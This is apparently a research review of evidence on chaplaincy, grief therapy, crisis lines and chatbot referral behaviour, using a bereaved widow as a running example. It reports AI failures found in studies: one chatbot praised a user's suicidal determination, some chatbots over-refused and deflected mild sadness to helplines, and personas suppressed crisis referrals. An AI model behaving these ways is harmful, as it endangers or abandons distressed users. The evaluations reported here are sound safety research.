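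Liefbroer, Foppen and colleagues (2025), in *The spiritual care intervention “In dialogue with your life story”*, studied home-based chaplaincy in the Netherlands, where the government has paid for home-based spiritual care in palliative care since 2019. Thirty-three chaplains each visited one to five seriously ill people and offered them six weekly one-hour sessions on their life story, relationships, connection with something greater, hope, despair, gratitude and regret. Of the 75 people who took part, nearly a third had no religious or spiritual affiliation.

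Anxiety fell and most measures of spiritual well-being rose, and these improvements lasted until at least about ten weeks after the sessions ended. Depression didn't change significantly. The sense of a relationship with something greater than oneself rose during the sessions but then declined, which is disappointing because a chaplain seems best placed to help with that part of the widow's trouble.

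The study by Liefbroer and colleagues had no comparison group. They had planned a randomised trial with three groups but gave it up because the pandemic made recruitment and random assignment impossible. Some of the improvement may reflect people adjusting to their illness or to the easing of the pandemic. Syfrah (2026) lists a newer trial of spiritual care for people with advanced cancer, which enrolled its first participant in February 2026 and should finish in 2029.

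### Spiritual care that isn't chaplaincy

*Efficacy of spiritual interventions in palliative care* (Austin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review in this field. It covers 27 systematic reviews, which include 431 studies and 55,759 participants, and concludes that spiritual care improves spiritual well-being, quality of life and mood. Most of this evidence is not about chaplains, so it does not prove that they help.

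Ten of the 27 reviews covered only dignity therapy, in which a dying person tells their life story and leaves a record of it for loved ones. Four covered only life review, a guided look back over one's life, and three covered only therapies centred on meaning. The other ten covered a mixture. Chaplains can deliver these therapies, but so can nurses, psychologists and others, and a good result for dignity therapy doesn't show that an ordinary chaplain visit works. It is even weaker evidence that a visit would help a healthy widow, since all the patients had a terminal illness.

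The totals also overstate the amount of evidence, because many studies appear in more than one review. Only 269 of the 431 studies are distinct, so some participants are probably counted more than once. When Austin and colleagues graded the reviews with a standard checklist, two were of moderate quality and four of low quality. The remaining 21 had at least two critical flaws each, and under the checklist's rules nobody should rely on such a review for an accurate summary. Only 11 reported any follow-up, from four days to three months.

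Results also vary by therapy. *Spiritual Care in Serious Illness*, a review of research from low- and middle-income countries, describes a Kenyan trial in which a single session of dignity therapy had no significant effect on quality of life, though anxiety improved moderately. In the same review, meaning-centred therapies strengthened people's sense of meaning, with smaller improvements in anxiety and spiritual well-being. The Belgian patients' sense of meaning didn't change after one visit from a chaplain. A structured course on meaning may therefore suit some people better than a conversation with a chaplain, if someone nearby offers it.

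### Chaplain or congregation

A religious person in distress can often choose between a chaplain and their own congregation. Research by the American cancer doctor Tracy Balboni and her colleagues suggests that patients with advanced cancer who felt spiritually supported by their medical team were more likely to enter a hospice. Those who felt well supported by a religious community were less likely to do so, and more likely to have intensive treatment in their last days.

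AAMC also cites a 2009 study in which terminal cancer patients who received spiritual care in hospital had quality-of-life scores 28% higher than those who didn't. It adds a 2011 estimate that routine spiritual care for such patients would save the United States $1.4 billion a year.

Someone who hopes for a miracle may both lean on their church and ask doctors to try everything, so these findings do not show that congregations push dying people into intensive care. Intensive treatment is not necessarily a mistake if the patient understood the choice and wanted it. The medical team includes doctors and nurses as well as chaplains, so the benefit of the team's support may not come from the chaplain. *Spirituality and Religiosity in End-of-Life Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* describes the evidence on spiritual care and intensity of treatment as mostly observational and insufficient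 to establish that spiritual care works.

The difference between hospital chaplains and outside clergy matters for some referrals. If a user's father is on a ventilator and the family can't agree whether to continue, a hospital chaplain can talk to the doctors and be present when the family decides. A priest from outside may know the family better and can speak with authority about what their church teaches. An AI could reasonably suggest both, and mention the chaplain first because the decision may be hours away.

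The widow has no such decision left to make. Her congregation has some practical advantages, since its members may have known her husband and will probably still be there in a year. A chaplain would be the better choice if the congregation contributed to her distress, or if she wants to say things about God that she wouldn't say to her priest.

### From the ward to a person typing at home

Hospital chaplains come to the bedside, but the widow would have to seek one out, as some people outside hospital do. In *The Contribution of Chaplaincy to Primary and Community Care*, Damen, Schuhmann and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 Dutch clients who had sought a chaplain because of existential concerns or a struggle that affected several areas of their lives.

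*What has been used to improve patients' spiritual health in primary care* found that referral to services similar to chaplaincy in family doctors' practices depended on staff recognising a spiritual need and knowing what was available locally. A chatbot might recognise the need, but it would also require an up-to-date list of local chaplains, and many places may have none. The review also notes that the services claimed to support people "of all faiths and none" but that nobody had formally tested this.

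The trials support modest claims about chaplaincy. A chatbot could reasonably tell the widow that some people feel calmer after talking to a chaplain, and that she doesn't need to be sure of her faith to see one. It shouldn't tell her that a chaplain will restore her faith or relieve a depression. The Indiana surrogates were less anxious weeks later, but they were a small group from one hospital, and the Belgian patients' faith didn't measurably change.

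None of these trials compared a chaplain with a chatbot, so nobody knows how much the widow would gain by moving from a chatbot to a chaplain. The simplest test would be to randomly assign people in spiritual distress to a chaplain, a chatbot or a short wait for a chaplain, and to measure all three groups some months later. Participants would know which group they were in, as the Indiana surrogates did, but including a chatbot group would at least help show how much of the benefit comes from simply getting a response.

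Desmet and colleagues excluded patients with severe mental health problems, and Liefbroer and colleagues excluded anyone with a current psychiatric disorder. These exclusions should limit how a chatbot uses the evidence, because neither study can show that a chaplain's visit would keep a suicidal person safe.

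## Outcome studies of grief treatment and crisis lines

A chatbot that refers a bereaved or suicidal user will usually name a therapist or a crisis line. Researchers have run far more randomised trials of grief therapy than of chaplaincy. The evidence on crisis lines is weaker than the evidence on grief therapy, although the 988 Lifeline alone has received more than 23 million contacts since it launched in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026).

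### Who benefits from grief treatment

*The Effectiveness of Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Bereaved Persons* (Currier, Neimeyer and Berman, 2008) combined 61 studies that compared bereaved people who received help with others who received none. The help included psychotherapy, support groups, writing exercises and a visiting service for widowed people. It typically lasted eight sessions and began 14 months after the death.

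Overall, grief treatment had a small effect when it ended and no significant benefit at follow-up, an average of eight months later, whereas psychotherapy for other problems usually has large and lasting effects. But the results differed when Currier and colleagues grouped the studies by the kind of people enrolled.

| People enrolled | End of treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone bereaved | No better than the passage of time | No better than the passage of time |
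| People at higher risk, such as parents whose child died violently | Small benefit | No significant benefit |
| People already struggling to adapt | Clear benefit, similar to psychotherapy for other problems | Benefit lasted |

Treatment adds little for most mourners because they recover without it. The untreated groups improved on average, and Currier and colleagues found no sign that the typical untreated person got worse. People with severe symptoms also tend to improve somewhat without treatment, which made the Belgian chaplaincy study hard to interpret. The grief treatment studies had comparison groups to account for this, and people with severe symptoms still improved more if they were treated.

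Age, sex, relationship to the dead person and time since the death didn't reliably predict who benefited from grief treatment. These studies therefore offer little support for a chatbot rule that sends every bereaved parent, or everyone in the first month after a death, to a therapist.

### Therapy for prolonged grief

The psychiatrist Katherine Shear and her colleagues developed a treatment for people whose grief remains disabling, and tested it in a randomised trial published in 2005. Over 16 weeks, the client retells the story of the death, including the most painful parts, and has an imagined conversation with the dead person under the therapist's guidance, which a griefbot doesn't provide. The client also works on new goals, because the treatment is based on the idea that people adapt by shifting their attention back and forth between the loss and the life that follows it.

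More than half of the clients responded, though a large minority didn't. The response rate was about twice that of similar people who had a general form of psychotherapy, which is a demanding comparison because both groups had a therapist's attention. A later review found that cognitive behavioural grief therapies worked better than no treatment, but that their advantage over ordinary supportive therapy became doubtful after allowing for researchers' loyalty to the methods they were testing. If the widow eventually needs treatment and can't find a specialist, a competent general therapist is still worth suggesting.

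The newest large review, *Care of Bereaved Persons* (Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione, 2026), searched the literature up to September 2025 and found 169 randomised trials. According to Epocrates' *Evidence supports psychotherapy for grief relief, but gaps remain* (2026), the review found moderately strong evidence that individual psychotherapy reduces grief, grief disorder and depression in bereaved adults. It found weaker evidence that expert-led support groups, or more contact with health care staff, may ease depression. For medication, peer support, self-help and arts therapies, the evidence was conflicting, insufficient or showed no benefit. Only 15 trials included children. HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026) adds that the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

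A bereavement group is one of the easiest places for a chatbot to refer someone. In 14 randomised trials with 1,519 participants, such groups had a slight advantage when they ended but no detectable advantage later. A group may still suit a widow who has nobody to talk to, but the chatbot should suggest it as company, not as an equivalent of therapy.

Earlier reviews mostly reached the same conclusion about who should have treatment. *The Efficacy of Bereavement Interventions* examined 33 reviews published between 2001 and 2021. Seven supported bereavement programmes without conditions, 24 supported them with reservations, and two found no support. Several of the reservations were that people benefited only if they were fairly distressed at the start. Wittouck, Van Autreve and colleagues (2011), in *The prevention and treatment of complicated grief*, went further and considered help appropriate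 only for people who had begun to show complicated grief, an older name for roughly the same condition as prolonged grief disorder.

### Can counselling harm people who grieve normally?

An older claim that grief counselling makes some ordinary mourners worse is based in large part on a 1999 analysis by Fortner. The psychologists Larson and Hoyt rejected the claim. Others replied that it was too early to dismiss Fortner's findings, which still needed more rigorous peer review. They also cited two studies of counselling that included social activities, in which the average effect was negative (−0.35, a small to moderate harm).

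I would not have a chatbot repeat this claim.

Some of the programmes that Currier and colleagues reviewed had negative effects, but programmes open to any bereaved person had an average effect close to zero. Sending an ordinary mourner to counselling will therefore most likely make no difference. The trials can't rule out harm to individuals, because an average near zero could include some people who were helped and others who were harmed. The better-supported objections to routine referral are that it wastes appointments and implies that mourning is an illness.

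### When grief warrants a referral

Schut and Stroebe, in *Interventions to Enhance Adaptation to Bereavement*, organise bereavement programmes by a public health framework. Primary prevention is for all bereaved people, secondary prevention is for those at higher risk, and tertiary prevention is for those who already have complications. A chatbot could match its response to these levels:

- For most mourners, it can listen, explain what grief is commonly like, and encourage contact with friends, family or a congregation.
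- For someone at higher risk, perhaps after a violent death, it can also ask how they are managing and mention a support service they could use if they want it.
- For someone whose grief stays severe and disabling, it should recommend a doctor or therapist.

Few bereaved people belong at the last level. Older research estimated that 10 to 15% struggle for many months or years, while Eisma estimates that 3 to 4% have prolonged grief disorder. *Interventions to Improve Care of Bereaved Persons*, a draft summary from AHRQ, a US government health research agency, also says that most people get through acute grief without formal help.

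Identifying those few is difficult. AHRQ found too little research on screening to judge how accurate the available tools are. A chatbot can ask the widow whether she is eating, sleeping and seeing anyone, but nobody knows how reliably such questions would pick out the people who need therapy.

She doesn't clearly need a therapist yet for her grief alone, though the chatbot could suggest seeing a doctor if the grief continues to keep her from living her life. Her wish to have died with her husband is a separate matter, and it would be unwise to wait and see whether it fades.

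### What callers report about crisis lines

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they called the Lifeline. Nearly 98% said the call helped them, and 88% said it stopped them from killing themselves, a little or a lot.

These figures are impressive but probably overstate how much the calls helped. At the end of the call, counsellors asked callers for permission to contact them again, but didn't ask anyone who needed emergency services. Some callers also seem to have overstated the call's effect. About a quarter said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts, yet only a tenth chose the answer for people who weren't at risk of acting. More than 50 callers must therefore have credited the call with stopping them from doing something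 they had been "not at all likely" to do.

About 41% of the callers had again thought about killing themselves since the call. These thoughts were more common among callers already in mental health treatment (50%) than among the rest (33%), perhaps because their problems were more persistent.

About half of the callers remembered getting a referral to a mental health service. Receiving one was not significantly related to whether suicidal thoughts returned, whether the call had stopped them from killing themselves, or how much it had helped. This doesn't show that referrals are useless, because two weeks is a short time to get an appointment and benefit from it. But callers did better on all three measures when they felt the counsellor had connected with them, worked on their problems with them and attended to their safety. Those who had made a plan for a future crisis were also more likely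 to say the call had stopped them "a lot" (73%, against 57% of those without a plan). If the same holds for chatbots, the conversation before a referral may matter at least as much as the referral.

### Changes during the call

Other researchers have listened to calls without taking part. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies, several of which used this method. In 100 recorded calls to an Australian helpline for young people, suicidal thinking fell significantly by the end of the call, though 14% of callers were still suicidal. In 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec, the urgency of suicidal thoughts fell in 16%, rose in 8% and stayed the same in 76%.

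A more recent review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, covers nine studies of telephone lines and reports that suicidal distress fell in all nine. This is compatible with the Quebec figures, because average distress can fall even when most callers don't change.

The quality of the counselling varied a lot. When researchers listened to 1,431 calls to an American crisis line network in 2003 and 2004, counsellors didn't ask half of the callers about suicidal thoughts. They fell below minimum standards in 16% of calls, and in four calls the counsellor told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. The current 988 rules and training are meant to prevent such failures, but the help someone gets after a chatbot refers them still depends on who answers.

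Someone typing to a chatbot may prefer to type to a counsellor as well. In an earlier study of the Lifeline's chat service, cited by Gould and colleagues, two-thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful, compared with 98% for telephone calls, and nearly half felt less suicidal by the end. However, the chat results came from automated surveys, and people may be franker with a form than with an interviewer.

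### Why randomised trials are rare

Only two of the 33 studies in Hoffberg and colleagues' review were randomised trials, and only one study of any kind had a low risk of bias. A conventional trial would have to leave some suicidal callers without an answer, which no responsible crisis line would do. Many callers are anonymous, so researchers can't easily follow up with them. Suicide is also rare, even among callers, so a trial would need a very large number of people to detect a difference in deaths.

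Researchers can randomise the service instead. In one of the two trials, they randomised when centres in the Lifeline network received a course in suicide intervention, then listened to 1,507 calls. By the end of the call, callers who spoke to trained counsellors seemed less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful than those who spoke to untrained ones. Nobody went without help, so the trial shows only that the training improved the calls, not how much a call helps compared with no call.

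The other trial tested programmes for relatives and friends of suicidal men. The men reportedly made fewer suicide attempts afterwards, but the published tables contained errors and many participants dropped out.

### Suicide deaths since 988

AJMC (2026) describes a research letter in *JAMA* that used national death records to compare suicides after 988 began with a projection from earlier trends. Between July 2022 and December 2024, 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901.

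The researchers made several comparisons to see whether 988 could explain the drop in deaths. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below it in the ten where they rose least. The drop was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* reports that the researchers saw no similar change in England, which had no comparable line at the time.

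These results are encouraging, but they don't show that 988 caused the whole reduction. Deaths fell almost as far below the projection in the low-uptake states as in the country overall, so something else was probably reducing suicides, or the projection was too high. The gap of 7.6 percentage points between the two groups of states better indicates 988's effect. It could still overstate that effect, because the states that expanded 988 most may also have invested more in other crisis services.

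### How many people follow a referral

Crisis lines also refer callers to other services, but most of those callers don't follow through soon. Hoffberg and colleagues describe two studies that asked callers about this roughly two weeks later. In the first, 33% of 392 callers referred to a mental health service had made or kept an appointment. In the second, 42% of 654 callers had followed through on a referral.

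In the second study, 77% of callers who were already in treatment used a mental health referral, compared with 26% of those who weren't. Callers with health insurance were also more likely to use one (60%, against 36% of those without). Depression and suicide risk made no difference, so a chatbot can't assume that the people in most danger will be the most willing to get help. It could ask the widow whether she already has a doctor or therapist she likes, because returning to someone familiar seems much easier than starting with a stranger.

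### Answering people's objections

Koko is an online peer support service where users post about their problems and reply to one another. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock used it to test whether a short automated exchange could persuade people in crisis to use a crisis service (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*). It is the closest trial to a chatbot talking with a distressed user.

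1. In August and September 2017, the app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups.
2. Classifiers, with human moderators for uncertain cases, flagged 1,580 of these users as possibly in crisis after they posted.
3. Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then carried on using the app.
4. The app asked the other group how likely they were to use the services. Only 22% said "very likely".
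5. The rest saw a menu of common objections. Tapping on one brought up a few sentences that acknowledged the concern and tried to correct any misconception.
6. Some hours later, the app asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services.

Among the people who answered, 48.9% of those who received the extra messages had used a service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. Only 41% answered. Counting everyone else as not having used a service reduces the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one extra person using a service for every 23 who received the extra messages. The gain is modest, but the messages cost almost nothing to send. The results rely on users' own reports, and one of the researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko.

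The control group's experience is roughly what happens when a chatbot shows a scripted hotline number. The objections help explain why so many people ignore it:

| Objection | Share of reluctant users |
|---|---|
| Wanted only to chat | 53.1% |
| Feared that the police would come | 42.5% |
| Felt their thoughts were too intense to share | 30.7% |
| Distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
| Had no phone | 13.7% |

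A chatbot could easily answer both the most common objection and the last one by mentioning that many crisis lines offer text or online chat. A reply that gives only a telephone number addresses neither objection.

A Dutch trial modelled on Koko's had a less encouraging result. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited people who had taken a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the national helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the helpline. Participants in both groups chose their main reason for not wanting to contact it from a list. One group then read advice tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help. The other group read the helpline's usual advice.

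Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given tailored advice clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the other group. The difference wasn't significant. People who read the tailored advice said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but the service is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did.

The two trials may be less contradictory than they seem. In the Koko trial, only the intervention group was asked whether they would use the services, and Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this question might have had an effect. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to think about why they were holding back. About a third of each group clicked through, whereas normally fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. This comparison is rough because the participants were volunteers and the last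 page offered only "exit" and "helpline", but it suggests that asking people what would stop them from calling could help more than giving them a well-written answer.

The most common reason in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough." The widow might well give the same reason, since she has said only that she wishes she had died. A chatbot could tell her that she can contact a crisis line even if she has no plan to kill herself.

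Neither trial tested whether giving people a scripted crisis-line number makes them feel worse. Ni and Yang plausibly argue that an abrupt safety message feels like rejection. In the Koko trial, however, about three-quarters of the people who answered said the bot had done a good job of helping them, and the groups did not differ significantly.

### Warm handoffs

None of these trials compared a warm handoff with a phone number. The nearest evidence comes from the American crisis line for veterans, which can refer callers to suicide prevention coordinators in the veterans' health system. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study that matched 13,444 referred callers with their medical records. Within a week, 91% of those who had used the system before attended in person, compared with 71% of those who hadn't.

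Those rates are far higher than the 33% and 42% among callers to other lines. The veterans also had their own health system, and about nine in ten had used it in the previous five years, so some would have attended anyway. The handoff probably raised attendance, but the study can't show by how much.

A randomised trial among American college students supports removing steps people must take to get care. HealthDay's *Digital therapy app improves mental health of college students* reports that 30% of students took up services within six months when researchers screened them and referred them elsewhere, compared with 74% when researchers gave them immediate access to a guided therapy app. Because the app was itself the service, the trial doesn't show that a chatbot could increase visits to a therapist by as much.

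*When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) cites an Australian survey in which crisis line users and the general public overwhelmingly preferred to speak to a real person. About half said they would be less inclined to contact a service if they knew it was automated. If a chatbot connects the widow to another automated system without telling her it is automated, it could put her off asking for help again.

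Follow-up contact may also help. In a study that Gould and colleagues cite, 80% of suicidal callers who received follow-up calls from the Lifeline said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. Like the newer study, this one is weakened by its reliance on callers' own judgement of what would otherwise have happened. Research in emergency departments has also linked safety planning combined with follow-up calls to less suicidal behaviour and more use of treatment.

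### Unwanted emergency dispatch

A referral to a crisis line can lead to police being sent to the person's home. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 491 callers at imminent risk in 2012. The odds of a dispatch without the caller's cooperation were more than twice as high with a volunteer as with other counsellors, and they fell by 8% for every additional four hours a week that the counsellor spent answering calls. Some of these dispatches might therefore have been avoidable.

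There is very little evidence on what happens to people after they contact a crisis line. Gould and colleagues' interviews left out callers who needed emergency services, and so missed the people most likely to feel betrayed by the call. *Use, Potential Use, and Awareness of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* reports that only 7 of 23 surveyed users in serious distress said they were very likely to use the line again. That sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, and the users' reasons are unknown.

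The dangers of a police response are better documented. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police involvement to arrests, injuries and shootings. A chatbot should therefore give the general emergency number only for a suicide attempt in progress or another immediate danger, not every time someone mentions suicide.

A chatbot should also be honest about the risk of a police visit. Koko told users who feared the police that visits happened in less than 1% of cases. In Drapeau's figures, they are rare overall but common when a counsellor judges the risk to be imminent. Koko's reassurance would have been reasonable for the widow if she had no plan to kill herself, but it would have badly misled someone who intended to act that night. A chatbot could say that most callers never get a visit, but that counsellors may send help without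 consent if they believe a life is in immediate danger.

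## Tests with scripted messages: how referral changes with severity

Some people will first hear of a crisis line or a grief therapist from a chatbot. The simplest way to learn when chatbots mention such help is to send them prepared messages and count the referrals in the replies. The researcher controls the wording, so two messages can differ only in how severe the problem is. Benson and colleagues published the most systematic test of this kind in November 2026.

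### 840 messages from two questionnaires

The researchers began with the Beck inventories, two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure depression and anxiety. Each covers 21 symptoms. For each of the 42 symptoms, they wrote messages at four levels of severity, from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe), and worded each message in five ways, for a total of 840. The insomnia messages range from sleeping well to getting up in the night and lying awake for a long time. Suicidal thinking is one of the 42 symptoms, but neither questionnaire has an item on grief or loss of faith.

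Eight small language models answered every message. Six were open-weight: OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The other two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, tested in March 2026. The results may not hold for the larger models that both companies sell.

A reply could contain three kinds of referral:

- to a mental health professional, such as a therapist
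- to another healthcare professional, such as a doctor
- to a helpline, if the reply gave its contact details

Advice to see a therapist "if symptoms worsen" counted as much as advice to see one today.

Another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, labeled the kinds of referral in each reply. To check its labels, a team member with training in psychology labeled 336 replies by hand. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model was weakest on helplines, finding only 79% of those the human found, so the study probably undercounts helpline referrals slightly.

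To separate the effect of severity from that of the symptom, Benson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's 840 replies:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + α₃C₃ + γ₂D₂ + … + γ₄₂D₄₂

p is the probability that a reply contains a referral. The D terms represent the symptoms, since some lead to more referrals than others at any severity. The C terms represent severity, with α₁ measuring the step from level 0 to 1, α₂ from 1 to 2, and α₃ from 2 to 3. If α₂ is significantly above zero, the model is more likely to refer at level 2 than at level 1 for the same symptom. Some kinds of referral never appeared at level 0, which would make an ordinary estimate of α₁ infinite. The researchers therefore used a version of the regression that penalises extreme values.

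### Mild and severe symptoms

All eight models referred far more often once a message mentioned any symptom, even a mild one. Further increases in severity had a less consistent effect.

| Kind of referral | From no symptom to a mild one | From mild to severe |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Significant rise in all eight models | Significant rise in some models |
| Mental health professional | Significant rise in all eight | Significant rise in many |
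| Healthcare professional | Significant rise | Rarely a significant rise |
| Helpline | Significant rise in the four models that often give helplines | Sometimes a significant rise in those four |

The models may still be able to tell mild symptoms from severe ones. Each level had only 210 messages per model, so the test could easily miss a modest rise in referrals. When Benson and colleagues repeated it with five or ten times as many messages, more of the steps between levels were statistically significant, though they were about the same size as before. A model might also express urgency through its wording. "See a doctor if this lasts more than two weeks" is much less urgent than "see a doctor today", but each counts as one referral.

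The severity levels also describe one symptom at a time. Severe indigestion alone doesn't call for a crisis line, so for most of the 42 symptoms, a good model shouldn't refer people to helplines much more often as severity rises.

The models also over-referred in some cases. Every model made a referral in reply to "My energy levels have not changed much", which describes no symptom.

All eight models were more likely to refer people with physical symptoms, such as a pounding heart or trembling hands, than people with emotional ones, such as hopelessness. They more often referred people with physical symptoms to doctors, and people with emotional symptoms to therapists and helplines. Sending someone with a pounding heart to a doctor is sensible because the cause may be physical, but making fewer referrals overall for hopelessness is harder to justify.

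### Helplines and suicidal messages

Half the models rarely gave a helpline: Llama, Claude Haiku, Qwen and OLMo. That sounds alarming, but most of the messages had nothing to do with suicide. The fifteen messages that expressed suicidal thoughts are a fairer test, and nearly all of them received a referral of some kind from every model. The destinations differed:

- Gemma, GPT-OSS and Mistral always gave both a helpline and a mental health professional.
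- Claude Haiku often gave both.
- GPT-5-Mini always gave a helpline but rarely suggested a mental health professional.
- OLMo, Llama and Qwen suggested a mental health professional more often than a helpline.

An overall helpline rate can mislead. Claude Haiku rarely gave a helpline across the whole test but often gave one for suicidal messages, roughly as a first aider should. The pattern in OLMo, Llama and Qwen is more worrying, because a therapist may have no appointment for weeks. But fifteen messages are too few to rank the models.

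What the widow wrote is close to the mildest suicidal message in the set, which is about sometimes wanting to go away forever but not intending to do it. If she sent only her wish to have died, any of these models would probably refer her, though some would be less likely than others to give her a number she could ring at two in the morning.

She might also have to scroll to find the helpline number. When a reply included one, it came on average 66% of the way through. GPT-5-Mini put it about halfway and Gemma at 86%, after an average of 885 words. Placing the number near the end is reasonable in a reply about insomnia, but someone thinking about suicide may not read that far. Long replies also conflict with the first-aid advice not to overwhelm people. Replies averaged 358 words, from 145 for Claude Haiku to 808 for Gemma.

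Benson and colleagues print all eight replies to "When I wake up I feel sad", and Mistral's is the worst. It said it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and listed seven helplines, including three for children or young people and one for American veterans. Under the study's criteria, this would count as a helpline referral, but an adult who had reported only sadness would learn mainly that the chatbot wouldn't discuss it. GPT-5-Mini asked how long the sadness had lasted and whether the person had thoughts of self-harm, gave the 988 number in case they did, and then offered practical suggestions.

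### Suggested diagnoses

The models suggested that the user might have a mental health condition in 23.5% of the 336 replies marked by hand. Telling someone that they might *feel* depressed didn't count. The rate ranged from 7.1% for Claude Haiku (3 of 42 replies) to 45.2% for Gemma (19 of 42). About a quarter of the messages described no symptom, so the rate was probably higher in replies to those that did.

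First aiders aren't supposed to diagnose, but a suggestion such as "this could be depression, and a doctor can check" is mild and might persuade someone to make an appointment. The same suggestion would do more harm to the widow, whose sadness four months after her husband's death doesn't need a diagnosis to explain it.

### Personas and other context

People rarely write to a chatbot without any context, so Benson and colleagues also put other text before the same messages. In one version, an earlier message described an ordinary event, such as an exam or a move to a new home, that the person was coping with either well or badly.

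Signs of bad coping significantly raised the overall referral rate in two of the eight models, lowered it in one and made no significant difference in the other five. Signs of good coping lowered the rate in six of the eight. The lower rate is reasonable if the person really is coping, but many people play down their troubles before admitting to them, and they may get fewer referrals as a result.

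The largest drops came from the Character.AI personas mentioned earlier. With ten of these as instructions, referrals fell significantly in all eight models, and by more than half in most of them. Referrals fell significantly even for the most severe symptoms.

Some of the descriptions almost guarantee this. One character likes "bullying the user and hurting their feelings", and another is extremely cruel to demons. The result therefore combines the effect of playing a character with the effect of playing an unkind one. A kind companion might refer more often, and so might any character whose instructions included a line about crises. The test also covers only the models' own words, and a classifier could still make the app show a crisis number.

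That classifier is very important for companion apps. If a company relied on the underlying model alone to meet New York's or California's crisis rules, its own character descriptions might suppress the behaviour those rules require.

Other additions to the message also reduced referrals in nearly every model, such as asking for help with a story, asking for no advice, or saying the message was hypothetical, which had a smaller effect. By first-aid standards, the drop after a request for no advice looks like a failure. The drop after a request for help with a story is harder to judge, because the user may just be writing about a sad character and not need a therapist.

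Larger and newer models have trouble with creative requests too. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 evaluation of dozens of models, the non-profit Transluce found most of them too willing to help with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

### Messages that become more suicidal

Benson and colleagues varied the severity of many symptoms, most of them not dangerous. Other researchers have focused on suicide. In August 2025, a team at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland published a test of 29 chatbots: 24 mental health products and five general assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. According to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the test messages followed the Columbia scale, starting with depression and ending with an intention to act immediately.

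No chatbot gave an adequate response. The researchers rated 15 as marginal, meaning the help fell short but was unlikely to increase the danger, and 14 as inadequate (Scienceline, *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds*, 2026). One chatbot praised the user's determination when the user hinted at going through with suicide.

Of the 23 chatbots that advised emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country, mostly the United States. Even after the researchers entered their location, only just over half of the chatbots gave the right number. This seems the most useful finding, because someone who has already decided to call may not get help if the number is wrong, and the problem should be fairly easy to fix. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran their tests outside the United States and often got American numbers too.

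The overall verdict depends more on what the researchers wanted to see. One of them, Wojciech Pichowicz, told the university that a chatbot should say directly, "I cannot help you. Call professional help immediately." One of Iftikhar's psychologists called a similar reply unethical because it rejected a lonely client. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues typically gave a similar stock reply 3 points out of 5. Someone who is about to act needs a short instruction to call for help, but a chatbot that sent the same words to the widow would meet Pichowicz's standard and fail the psychologist's.

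*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that chatbots usually agreed with experts at the extremes of risk but not in between. In the largest of these studies, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Experts had graded the questions by how dangerous an answer could be. GPT-4o mini and Claude always answered the safest questions directly, and all three models declined the most dangerous ones. Between those extremes, the grade made no significant difference to whether the models answered.

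McBain and colleagues measured direct answers rather than referrals. In another study in the review, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran in a set of written cases. A simple count of referrals would give it a perfect score, even though its advice did not change with how acute the danger was.

### ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent safety test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February. They wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 versions, which produced 960 replies. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

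The study also checked whether a crisis message appeared when a patient described suicidal thoughts. According to the abstract, which Medical Brief quotes, these messages appeared unpredictably, and more often when the patient named no specific method than when the patient named one. They should have appeared more often when the patient named a method, because such thoughts rank higher on the Columbia scale.

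This study tested a finished product with its safety features switched on, whereas Benson and colleagues sent messages straight to the models. The study therefore shows that a separate alert doesn't necessarily make up for what a model misses. But its 60 cases covered 21 areas of medicine, so probably only a few were about suicide, and the reversed pattern may come from those few. OpenAI may also have changed the alert since February.

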